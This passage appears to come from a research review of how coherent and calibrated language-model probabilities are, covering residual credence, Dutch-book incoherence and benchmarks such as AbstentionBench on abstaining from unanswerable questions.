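Choice answers are much better calibrated on ordinary tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.028 for nearly 280,000 Choice answers from 22 datasets. The distortion Porcedda found may be specific to questions that supply a probability and ask for a true-or-false answer. If an event has a probability of 0.6, "True" is the better choice, and Jev may be reporting its confidence in that choice instead of the probability of the event.

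### Uncertainty about which listed answer is right

Even if Jev does have an uncertain share, it would not be residual credence, because "True" and "False" cover every possibility. The object drawn is either a zor or it is not. With 800 zors and 200 nifs, the right probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves nothing for another answer. In the earlier example, where the list offered only Sydney and Melbourne, some probability was left over for Canberra.

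Porcedda's wording does give some reason for Jev to need a third option. The Choice question asks for the "truth status" of a proposition, and a probability of 0.4 does not settle whether the proposition is true. "Undetermined" would be a sensible reply, but as an abstention rather than a rejection of both options. Rescaling with $T/(T+F)$ would hide both abstention and residual credence, so the formula cannot show which one Jev left out.

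Porcedda describes his model as an account of how Score and Choice answers are related, and says the results do not prove that Jev represents a third truth value internally. He also notes that an average may not capture all the information in a Score answer. An average of 0.5 could come from probability concentrated on "Slightly false" and "Slightly true" or split between "Completely false" and "Completely true". The full distributions might distinguish these cases, but the uncertain share in his model depends only on the average.

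### Adding "uncertain" as an option

The most direct test would repeat the Choice questions with "uncertain" as a third option. In the worked example, Porcedda's model predicts probabilities of 0.400 for "True", 0.367 for "uncertain" and 0.233 for "False". Across all the problems, the probability of "uncertain" should match the inferred share and be highest when the Score average is about 0.34. If it is highest near 0.5 instead, Jev may tend to abstain, but not in the way Porcedda inferred. If it stays close to zero, the inferred share probably does not exist.

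The three-share model also predicts that the ratio of "True" to "False" will not change when "uncertain" joins the list. This prediction needs a control, because adding almost any option changes Jev's ratios. Rajput and colleagues started with two options, the correct label and its strongest rival, and added a third. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically raised or lowered the odds between the original two by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. That could move a probability of 0.632 to about 0.58 or 0.68. The removal test in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* could have missed such changes, because it compared only averages.

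An experimenter should therefore also ask the questions with an irrelevant third option, such as "purple", and average over repeated calls and different orders. The change from adding "uncertain" would be evidence about that option only if it were larger than the change from adding "purple". Asking about both a proposition and its negation would show whether Jev is biased toward the word "True".

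A small change to Porcedda's problems would make them test residual credence. Suppose a container holds 500 zors, 300 nifs and 200 objects of a third kind, and the only answer options are "zor", "nif" and "neither". The right probability for "neither" is 0.2. An experimenter could vary the number of third-kind objects and check whether Jev's probability for "neither" rises and falls with the right value. Repeating the questions with the third kind listed by name would show how much of any error comes from Jev's general tendency to exaggerate. The exam and diagnosis tests can't measure residual credence this precisely, because they show only whether the right answer is missing, not how probable a model should consider that.

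## Whether probabilities for a claim and its alternatives add up

A forced choice rescales a model's probabilities so that they sum to 1, which hides any credence in unlisted answers. An experimenter can avoid the rescaling by asking about each listed answer in a separate yes-or-no question. The implied residual credence is then 1 minus the sum of the probabilities for the listed answers. This calculation works only if the separate probabilities are consistent with each other, and they often aren't. In a test with complete lists, where the residual should have been 0, two models' probabilities implied average residuals from −0.14 to 0.33.

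### Calculating the implied residual

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.08 to the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 0.02 to the statement that Melbourne is. The implied residual is 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.90. In general, if $s_i$ is the probability of listed answer $i$,

$$r = 1-\sum_i s_i.$$

Negating an answer gives a second estimate. "The capital is not Sydney" is true if the capital is Melbourne or any unlisted city, so subtracting Melbourne's probability from it should leave the same residual. If $n_k$ is the probability that answer $k$ is wrong,

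$$r = n_k-\sum_{i\neq k} s_i.$$

A model that gave "not Sydney" only 0.70 would have a residual of 0.90 by the first formula and 0.68 by the second, and its answers would provide no basis for choosing between them.

The two formulas agree exactly when $s_k+n_k=1$. Coherent probabilities always meet this condition, however large the residual, because "not Sydney" already includes the unlisted cities. Any gap between $s_k+n_k$ and 1 is therefore entirely error. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used identities of this kind in an early test of language models, with pairs of events such as rainy and cold weather.

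### Ten questions about three labels

Li and colleagues tested these relations on 160 items with three possible labels each. In 100 of them, the model decided whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it decided whether passages from a medical study support a yes, a no or an inconclusive answer to a research question. Every question stated that exactly one of the three labels applies, so the correct residual is 0.

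For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. In a tenth question, they asked which label applies. They put all ten questions to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with its reasoning switched off. For Qwen they used two readouts. The first-token readout is the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply, rescaled to sum to 1. The second is a probability that the model writes out. They collected it only for the claims and their negations. The table compares the 480 pairs of a claim and its negation.

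| Result for a claim and its negation | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between their sum and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both accepted | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both rejected | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's gap is the smallest, but it is larger than random variation would produce. Jev's answers vary slightly when the same request is repeated, which alone would produce a gap of about 0.013.

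Jev's probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average, which implies a residual of −0.14. Coherent credences cannot have a negative residual. Qwen's first-token probabilities sum to 0.71, so the same calculation gives a residual of 0.29 for a fourth label, although the question allowed only three. The next table shows the average residual from three calculations, derived from the average answers that Li and colleagues report. X is one label, and Y and Z are the other two.

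| Calculation | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the probabilities of X, Y and Z | −0.14 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| "Not X" minus the probabilities of Y and Z | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1 minus the probabilities of X and of "Y or Z" | 0.00 | 0.33 | – |

All eight figures should be 0. Qwen's first-token residual falls from 0.29 to 0.02 when the calculation uses "not X", because the probability of "not X" is too low by nearly as much as the combined probability of Y and Z is. An experimenter who used only that calculation would see almost no error, even though the readout is badly incoherent.

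Qwen's stated probabilities give the implied residual closest to 0, but they are coarse. About 70% of them are either 0.95 or 0.05. If a model gives 0.95 to one label and 0.05 to each of the other two, the probabilities sum to 1.05, and the implied residual is −0.05 merely because the model tends to write those values.

Stronger models may give more consistent probabilities. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed almost exactly to 1. This is encouraging for the method, but a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation can sum to 1 even if its probabilities for three or more answers do not.

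### What it means to reject a claim and its negation

In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's first-token readout put both the claim and its negation below 0.5. For the label "entailment", it gave the claim 0.11 on average and the negation only 0.42. The negation is true whenever the claim is not, so no third outcome can account for the missing 0.47, and it should not be read as doubt comparable to the "uncertain" share that Porcedda inferred for Jev.

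Li and colleagues conclude that this readout gives too little probability to complements, meaning statements that some label other than X is right. On average, the probability was 0.17 too low when the question used "not" and 0.23 too low when it named the two other labels. The word "not" can't be the main cause, since the error was larger without it.

This matters for residual credence because "something else" is also a complement, the claim that none of the listed answers is right. If a readout underrates complements in general, it will probably give "something else" too low a probability when an experimenter asks about it directly. Yet subtracting the same readout's probabilities for the listed answers from 1 gives a residual that is too large. The same distortion could therefore lead an experimenter who asks directly to conclude that the model has almost no residual credence, and one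 who subtracts to conclude that it has plenty. Li and colleagues did not ask about "something else", so the prediction about asking directly is untested.

The distortion may not be specific to complements. Probabilities for single labels were also too low, by an average of 0.095. As a share of the correct average, which is 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for complements, the shortfalls are 29% for single labels, 25% for "not X" and 35% for "Y or Z". A general bias toward the word "no" would explain most of the shortfall.

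Another experiment supports the idea that answer words and positions matter. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) built 1,000 small artificial populations for which they could calculate every probability exactly. They took first-token-style readouts from Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model from the same family. The version trained further after pretraining erred in the opposite direction. Its probabilities for an event and its complement summed to more than 1 in every pair, and to about 1.80 on average. When Chen and Li reversed the order of "no" and "yes" and swapped their identifiers, the average gap from 1 fell from 0.80 to 0.44. The populations and events hadn't changed, so much of the original gap came from how the answers were presented.

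### Splitting and merging answers

Jev's three probabilities sum to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items in the test by Li and colleagues, which is the subadditivity that support theory predicts for people. The probabilities from Qwen's first-token readout sum to less than 1 on 132 items.

Jev's excess resembles the bias toward one half that Costello and Watts derived from random errors in people's memory. On average, Jev's probabilities were 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for "Y or Z", close to the equal and opposite errors their formula predicts. But the formula predicts the same shortfall for "not X", where Jev's probabilities were 0.007 too high, so wording evidently matters as well.

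Jev gave "Y or Z" a probability 0.050 lower than "not X", and Qwen's first-token readout gave it one 0.063 lower. This is the reverse of support theory's unpacking effect, which would make "Y or Z" seem more probable than "not X".

People sometimes show the reverse effect. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes how an event can seem less likely when its description is split into one unlikely part and a remainder. Adding examples to a catch-all, as in "something else, such as Perth", might therefore lower the probability assigned to it if the examples are unlikely.

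In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested decision models that answer questions about images. They took 1,050 multiple-choice questions and merged some of the options into one. On a question about where a guitar is relative to a dog, the smallest model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When "upper left" and "bottom right" were merged into "upper left or bottom right", the model gave the merged option only 0.31 and chose "center".

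Across 3,427 merged options, this model assigned the merged option a probability that was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its parts' probabilities. In 31% of cases, the merged option's probability was at least 5 points lower than that of its most probable part. The average shortfall was smaller in the largest model, at 5.4 points. Training the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but its shortfall grew slightly, to 12.3 points.

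Noh and colleagues found that the average of a merged option's parts predicted its strength better than their sum did. If models treat a catch-all the same way, its probability will be far too low whenever it covers many answers. For example, if ten unlisted diseases should each get a probability of 0.05, "another disease" should get 0.50, but a model that scored it like a typical member would give it only 0.05. This would resemble the fault-tree experiment, in which the catch-all's probability barely rose relative to the battery branch's when it covered three more causes. The parallel between merged options and catch-alls is loose, because only merged options name their members.

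### How far forecasts are from coherence

The tests so far give a separate figure for each relation between answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines all the relations into one measure. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit. One exists against a set of probabilities exactly when they are incoherent.

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 language models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Four ranges can form 14 events, not counting the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session and then calculated the largest profit that bets at the stated probabilities could guarantee, per unit staked. This equals

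$$\ell=\min_{\pi}\max_i\,\bigl|\pi(E_i)-p_i\bigr|,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $E_i$ and $\pi$ is any coherent assignment of probabilities. In other words, $\ell$ is the smallest limit on changes to individual probabilities that would still allow someone to make them all coherent.

In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two parts sum to 0.7833, which leaves a residual of 0.0334 from the whole, although no third part exists. An opponent could buy bets on the parts and sell a bet on the whole for a guaranteed profit, which is 0.0111 if the stake is divided equally among the three bets.

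Average $\ell$ across 100 combinations of stock and date ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (scored as 0 or 1), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a model with a respectable accuracy score can still have an unusable implied residual.

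Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when the prompt told the model to count those returns and start from the proportions. A news headline about the company also made the answers less coherent. So did notes that should not have mattered, such as a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and some of these notes increased incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed "around 70%".

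A guess of 70% can be reasonable for at most one of four exclusive ranges, but it appears beside each of them in separate sessions. If the guess pulls each answer upward, the sum rises above 1 and the implied residual (1 minus the sum) becomes negative. Averaging repeated answers would not help much, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

### Asking about all the answers together

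When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single prompt, the incoherence nearly vanished, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports a similar result for dice. When Google's Gemma model reasoned about an event and its complement in the same prompt, its two probabilities almost always summed to 1 and were more accurate than its separate answers.

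Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show that the effect extends beyond dice and stock prices. They started with forecasting questions from ForecastBench about political, economic and cultural events, such as whether a Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. From these, they built ten scenarios for each of three rules: that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes covering every possibility sum to 1, that an event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes, and that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

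In separate conversations, models broke the relevant rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates count violations but don't measure their size, so they can't show how far off an implied residual would be. The drop suggests that the models can apply the rules when their earlier answers are in context.

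Probabilities that add up within one conversation are weaker evidence of a stable credence than probabilities that add up across several. A model that has already given 0.6 and 0.3 can get 0.1 for the last answer by subtracting. If the list is incomplete and has no catch-all, subtracting can make the listed probabilities sum to 1 and hide the residual, just as rescaling does. If the list has a catch-all, subtracting makes the total correct, but the catch-all's share may still be wrong. The students in the fault-tree experiment underrated the catch-all even though their estimates summed to 100.

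Jev does no better when it receives the questions together. Li and colleagues found that sending all ten questions in one request changed its answers by 0.0116 on average, about as much as repeating the separate requests did (0.0118). This fits TypeSafe's statement that Jev evaluates each question independently.

### Categories called "other"

Decision models can also give inconsistent probabilities when their options form a hierarchy. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested Jev and Laya on 2,500 questions and requests from three datasets. Each example has a broad category, such as location, and a narrower label, such as city. Joy asked for the broad category in one question and the narrower label in another, then added up the narrower labels' probabilities within each category. These sums should equal the probabilities the models gave the broad categories directly, but making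 them match would have required moving an average of 22% to 35% of Jev's probability to a different category, and 42% to 69% of Laya's.

A mismatch of this kind can arise because a model interprets two questions differently, even if its probabilities are coherent. Jev gave the label "pay bill" a probability of 1.00 for a request to pay an electricity bill. When asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave no probability to "banking", the dataset's category for bill payments. "Utility" is a natural reading of the request, so the model probably took the two questions to mean different things. An implied residual can be distorted in the same way whenever the wording changes between questions.

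Some of the narrower labels are themselves catch-alls. In TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by the kind of answer they require, questions about places without their own label belong to "location: other". Jev's most frequent error there was labeling such questions "city", which it did 14 times. This looks like the tendency to choose named answers seen in the exam tests, but the count alone doesn't give an error rate. Jev made the opposite mistake on MASSIVE, a dataset of spoken commands, where 11 requests to play an audiobook were labeled "audio volume: other" when Joy combined its answers about broad and narrow categories. Those errors occurred because Jev initially favored the broad category "audio", so they are weak evidence that it tends to choose catch-alls.

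These labels also differ from "none of the above" because the dataset gives them specific content. CLINC150, the dataset with the electricity bill, would allow a better test because it includes requests that fit none of its 150 labels. Joy left those requests out because the comparison needed a complete list of labels. Asking a model about each label separately for those requests would show whether the probabilities fall when no label fits.

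### A shortened list for a language model

No study seems to have directly repeated the fault-tree experiment with language models by removing named answers from a list and checking whether their probability moves to a catch-all. Noh and colleagues came closest by removing one option from each image question. The remaining options should have kept their relative probabilities, but in the smallest model, an average of 6.4% of the probability was on different options than this predicts. Changing only the order of the options moved 5.5%, so removing an option may have had little effect of its own. Neither this test nor the removal test on Jev, d1 and Luna included a catch-all that could receive the removed option's probability.

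People's judgements also depend on how a question divides the possibilities. They give a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday", although the two statements are equivalent. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't), and the second suggests seven, one for each day. A list with a catch-all raises the same problem, because a model may start by giving every option an equal share. With four named answers and "other", "other" would start at 0.20 regardless of how much it covers.

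Forecasts with several possible outcomes would suit this test. Filbry and colleagues illustrate their method by asking whether Brazil, France, Germany or Italy will win the World Cup. A model whose probabilities for these four countries sum to 0.60 need not be incoherent, since another country could win. An experimenter could list eight countries and "any other country" in one conversation, then only four of those countries and the same catch-all in another. The probability of the catch-all should rise by exactly the total for the four removed countries. Someone may already have run a forecasting test with an "other" outcome, but neither Filbry and colleagues nor Andrews and Sarkar report one.

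### How large a residual would have to be

On complete lists, Jev's three probabilities summed to more than 1 on every item but one. A sum below 1 would therefore be good evidence of credence in an unlisted answer. The average excess was 0.14, so if the excess stayed the same, that credence would have to be larger than 0.14 to bring a typical sum below 1.

The excess probably depends on how close Jev's probabilities are to 0 or 1. The average gap between 1 and the sum for a claim and its negation was 0.142 when Jev gave the claim a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when it gave the claim at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. If Jev gave three listed answers 0.02 each, the implied residual would be 0.94, and an error of a few hundredths would hardly matter. But a residual of 0.20 could disappear completely on a question where Jev gives the listed answers intermediate probabilities.

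With Qwen's first-token readout, the residual (1 minus the sum of the probabilities) must be much larger to be good evidence of credence in an unlisted alternative. The three probabilities summed to less than 1 on 132 of the 160 complete lists. Li and colleagues' confidence interval suggests that the sums had a standard deviation of about 0.24 around their average of 0.71. If they were roughly normally distributed, about 2.5% of complete lists would have a sum below 0.25, or a residual above 0.75.

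For the stock forecasts, each probability is by definition at most $\ell$ away from a coherent value, so the sum for the four ranges can be wrong by at most $4\ell$. This limit averages 0.008 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a residual of a few hundredths would be visible under the original prompt. If a stray remark increased the incoherence tenfold, the limit would be about 0.08. For Mistral Small 3.2, the limit is 0.80 even without such a remark.

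Small errors of this kind do not prove that a residual is accurate. A model that always gave 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to its negation, whatever the item, would pass every test in the study by Li and colleagues. Chen and Li asked for the same probability in two formats, a yes-or-no question and a choice between two options. The answers differed between formats by an average of 0.063 for the decision model Kev and 0.194 for Jev, but Kev's answers were further from the correct probability, with an average error of 0.294 compared with Jev's 0.186. Two calculations of a residual could likewise agree on 0.30 when the evidence supports only 0.05.

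Comparing complete lists with incomplete ones across many questions is more sensitive than looking at one question, because errors that affect both kinds of list equally cancel out. The experimenter would have to delete the right label from half of the lists and remove the statement that exactly one listed label applies. With 160 lists of each kind and the same scatter as in Li and colleagues' data, a difference in the average implied residual of about 0.03 for Jev, or 0.05 for Qwen's first-token readout, would be larger than chance would normally produce. Such a difference would show that the model's probabilities respond to the missing answer, even if its residual credence on any single question remained uncertain.

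## Questions that have no answer: AbstentionBench and later tests

Some open-ended questions have no answer that anyone can give. If a user asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics, for example, a model should reply that the organisers have not chosen one. Language models recognise many such questions but miss a large share, and training them to reason at length has often made them worse at recognising them. Some models write that information is missing and then answer anyway, so a direct answer is weak evidence that a model gives no credence to the possibility that a question is unanswerable.

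Tests of this kind are older than today's chatbots. In SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published in 2018, a program answers questions about a passage and has to detect when the passage doesn't contain the answer. One passage describes events that the University of Chicago holds in January and May, and the question asks what it holds in February. SelfAware, which Yin and colleagues released in 2023, has no passages and mixes questions that have known answers with ones that don't. Other tests are multiple-choice and list "I don't know" as an option. *Abstain-R1* (2026) removes that option from one of them, because a question that lists it always has a correct answer among its options. In an open question, the model has to produce "I don't know" without seeing it listed.

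### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers chose 17 of the datasets from 82 existing ones they reviewed, and made the other three by deleting the background from mathematics and science questions. One arithmetic problem became just "How many bolts in total does it take?"

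AbstentionBench sorts the questions into six categories. The table gives an example of each, along with the recall of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is the share of such questions on which it abstained.

| Category | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale information | The current audience score of the latest *Rings of Power* season | 95% |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed the NCAA basketball tournament | 82% |
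| Unknown answer | The host of the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| Subjective | The most innovative inventor alive | 73% |
| Missing context | Whether Betty or James, who both saw a college counselor, wants to study science | 69% |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53% |

In most of these categories, a model can abstain without giving credence to an unlisted alternative. Some country may well host the 2050 Olympics, but a model can decline to name one because it spreads its credence over many countries. Questions with a false premise are different because every direct answer is wrong. Llama abstained least on these questions.

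### How a judge model scores abstention

Models can decline to answer in many ways, so Kirichenko and colleagues had a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B read each question and reply and judge whether the model had abstained. Under its instructions, a reply counts as an abstention if it expresses strong doubt, asks for clarification, corrects a premise or presents several points of view. For example, when Qwen 2.5 said that the choice of the most innovative inventor was subjective and then listed several candidates, its reply counted as an appropriate abstention.

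The researchers labelled 300 replies by hand, using half to develop the judge and half to test it. The judge's classifications matched their labels 88% of the time. It identified 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it classified as abstentions were correct. However, its prompt also included the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label could be wrong. This may have made the judge more likely to classify a reply as an abstention when abstaining was appropriate, which would make models look better at distinguishing questions they should answer from those they should not.

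### What the models did

Average recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from 43% to 71%. Qwen 2.5 32B scored highest, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Size made almost no difference among the Llama 3.1 models, which scored 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion.

The datasets also contain answerable questions, so the researchers could count unnecessary abstentions. On most datasets, nearly all of a typical model's abstentions were appropriate. For example, if half of the questions are unanswerable, a model abstains on 70% of those, and 95% of its abstentions are appropriate, then it declines only about 4% of the answerable questions. Such a model distinguishes between answerable and unanswerable questions, although it still tries to answer many that have no answer.

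Models may be more likely to answer an unanswerable question when it comes with a list of options. Researchers removed the background information from questions in three datasets. On the arithmetic problems from GSM8K, which have no answer options, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 91% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained 95% of the time. Both abstained less often on the multiple-choice questions. Llama abstained on 53% of those from GPQA and 70% of those from the mathematics part of MMLU, while o1 abstained on 78% and 70%. Some models almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

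These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the options, because the subjects differ too. Options can also hint at the missing background. With its background removed, one GPQA question became "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of places in and around a cell. A biologist might guess from the options that the chain is a protein and make a reasonable choice.

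### Reasoning models abstain less

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how reasoning affects abstention by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The models in each pair share an architecture and earlier training.

| Ordinary model and its reasoning version | Recall, ordinary | Recall, reasoning | Accuracy on answerable questions, ordinary | The same, reasoning |
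|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and s1.1 | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of 24%, is the average of the two falls in percentage points. As a share of the ordinary models' recall, the fall was about 35%. The reasoning versions were slightly more accurate on questions with an answer, so the training had not simply failed.

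The way the researchers ran the reasoning models may have contributed to the fall. They stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and made the model give a final answer. For s1.1 they also added the words "Final Answer:", a cue the ordinary models did not get. Some reasoning training also has a much smaller effect. The last training stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models, rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, and it lowered recall by only one or two points. The reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's.

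The result also holds beyond those two pairs. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison in six families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning models did worse.

Models often point out the problem in their written reasoning. When asked how many bolts "it" takes, s1.1 wrote that it needed more context. It considered the Golden Gate Bridge and the Channel Tunnel, wrote that it had no idea about the tunnel, and gave 1,000,000 as its final answer. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final reply, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions, but also more on answerable ones, because the reasoning often includes doubts about those too. Letting s1.1 reason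 for longer made it more accurate but did not make it abstain more.

A system prompt, which gives a model instructions before the user's question, helped both kinds of model. The prompt's instructions were to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to ask for clarification when a question was vague or made a wrong assumption, and to choose a listed option only with enough information. Recall rose, and abstentions remained about as likely to be appropriate as before. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt can fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But the prompt contains no information about any particular question, so if it mainly adds appropriate abstentions, the models must already have been able to recognise that many of the questions they used to answer called for abstention.

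### Recognising a flaw and answering anyway

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this ability in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. One problem asks for the value of an expression containing ⊗ but never defines the operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information.

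In many of the failures, the model never finished its reply. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unsolvable problems and invented the missing information on 28%. On the other 55%, it was still reasoning when it reached the token limit, often because it kept returning to the same gap. For Qwen3-8B, the shares were 47%, 17% and 36%, respectively. Counting only abstentions would group these unfinished replies with confident answers, even though a model that keeps returning to a missing definition is not ignoring it.

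The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at many points, such as each "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model could correctly reply "I don't know" at one of these points. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the right reason. This evidence is suggestive, but asking for an explanation tells the model that the problem has no solution, and a long chain of reasoning offers many chances to say "I don't know". Interrupting the model in the same way on solvable problems would show how often it says this without good reason.

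Liu and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable. Their probe is a linear classifier, which computes

$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations at one token, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. They trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems and averaged the predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy on new problems rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it ended above 80%.

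A probe that detected only the problems on which a weak model abstained would be less accurate than this. Suppose half of the problems are unsolvable and the model abstains on 17% of those. Such a probe would be right 58% of the time, even if it classified every solvable problem correctly. To reach 80%, it would also have to recognise at least half of the unsolvable problems on which the model did not abstain.

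The activations therefore hold information that the final reply often doesn't reflect. It is less clear whether this amounts to a credence because, as Keeling and Street object, information in the activations need not be a belief. By the end of the reasoning, the probe may also be picking up doubts that the model has already written down. High probe accuracy before the model writes down any doubt would be better evidence of a hidden judgement.

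As a remedy, the researchers have a program check the probe after each segment of reasoning. If the predicted probability that the problem is unsolvable passes a threshold, the program inserts a warning that information may be missing, tells the model not to make assumptions, and ends the reasoning early. The table gives the results on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before | After | Correct on solvable problems, before | After |
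|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. After the intervention, 84% to 88% of abstentions came with the right reason, so most were not blanket refusals. The method requires access to the model's activations and labelled problems to train the probe.

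When Liu and colleagues ended the reasoning early without inserting the warning, the three models they tested invented answers more often than with no intervention. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 17% to 30%. Pressing a model to conclude can evidently make it give a definite answer while its doubts are unresolved, which is one reason to suspect that the "Final Answer:" cue had the same effect in the earlier comparison.

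### Two remedies from 2026

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Answering the Wrong Question* that when a model answers but should have abstained, it has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. Their method, trace inversion, has the model write out its reasoning and then reconstruct the question from that reasoning alone. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original, and the system abstains if at least two find a mismatch. One question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The reconstruction asks who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which shows that the model had replaced a missing fact with a stereotype.

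The researchers counted a decision as correct if the system abstained when the model's answer would have been wrong, or answered when it would have been right. Across four models and nine datasets, trace inversion beat all five other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations. Its average gain over the best of them was 8.7 percentage points. Only three of the datasets contain unanswerable questions, so the results mostly show that the method can predict a model's mistakes. But its scores on those three were only 3 to 7 points lower than on other datasets from the same domain, compared with an average drop of 14 to 20 points for the other methods.

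The method has the drawback of prompting the model three times for each question. It also leaves the decision to abstain to the system rather than the model. The system can abstain on a question that the model answered without expressing doubt, so these abstentions are not evidence of the model's own credence.

Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the training instead. They found that reasoning models typically mentioned missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. They therefore trained models with a reward for stopping soon after that point:

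$$r=0.5+0.5\,a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the final reply is right and 0 if it is wrong, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 5 and correctly abstains scores 0.625 if its reasoning is 20 sentences long and 0.917 if it stops after sentence 6.

This training raised recall by an average of 17.5 points across three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward, which gave credit for right replies and penalised length, shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable,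 so the models may have learned partly to expect missing information. But a model that had only learned to decline would have lost more than 3 points on the answerable questions. The method needs a second model to check each sentence during training, and nobody yet knows whether it works as well on much larger models.

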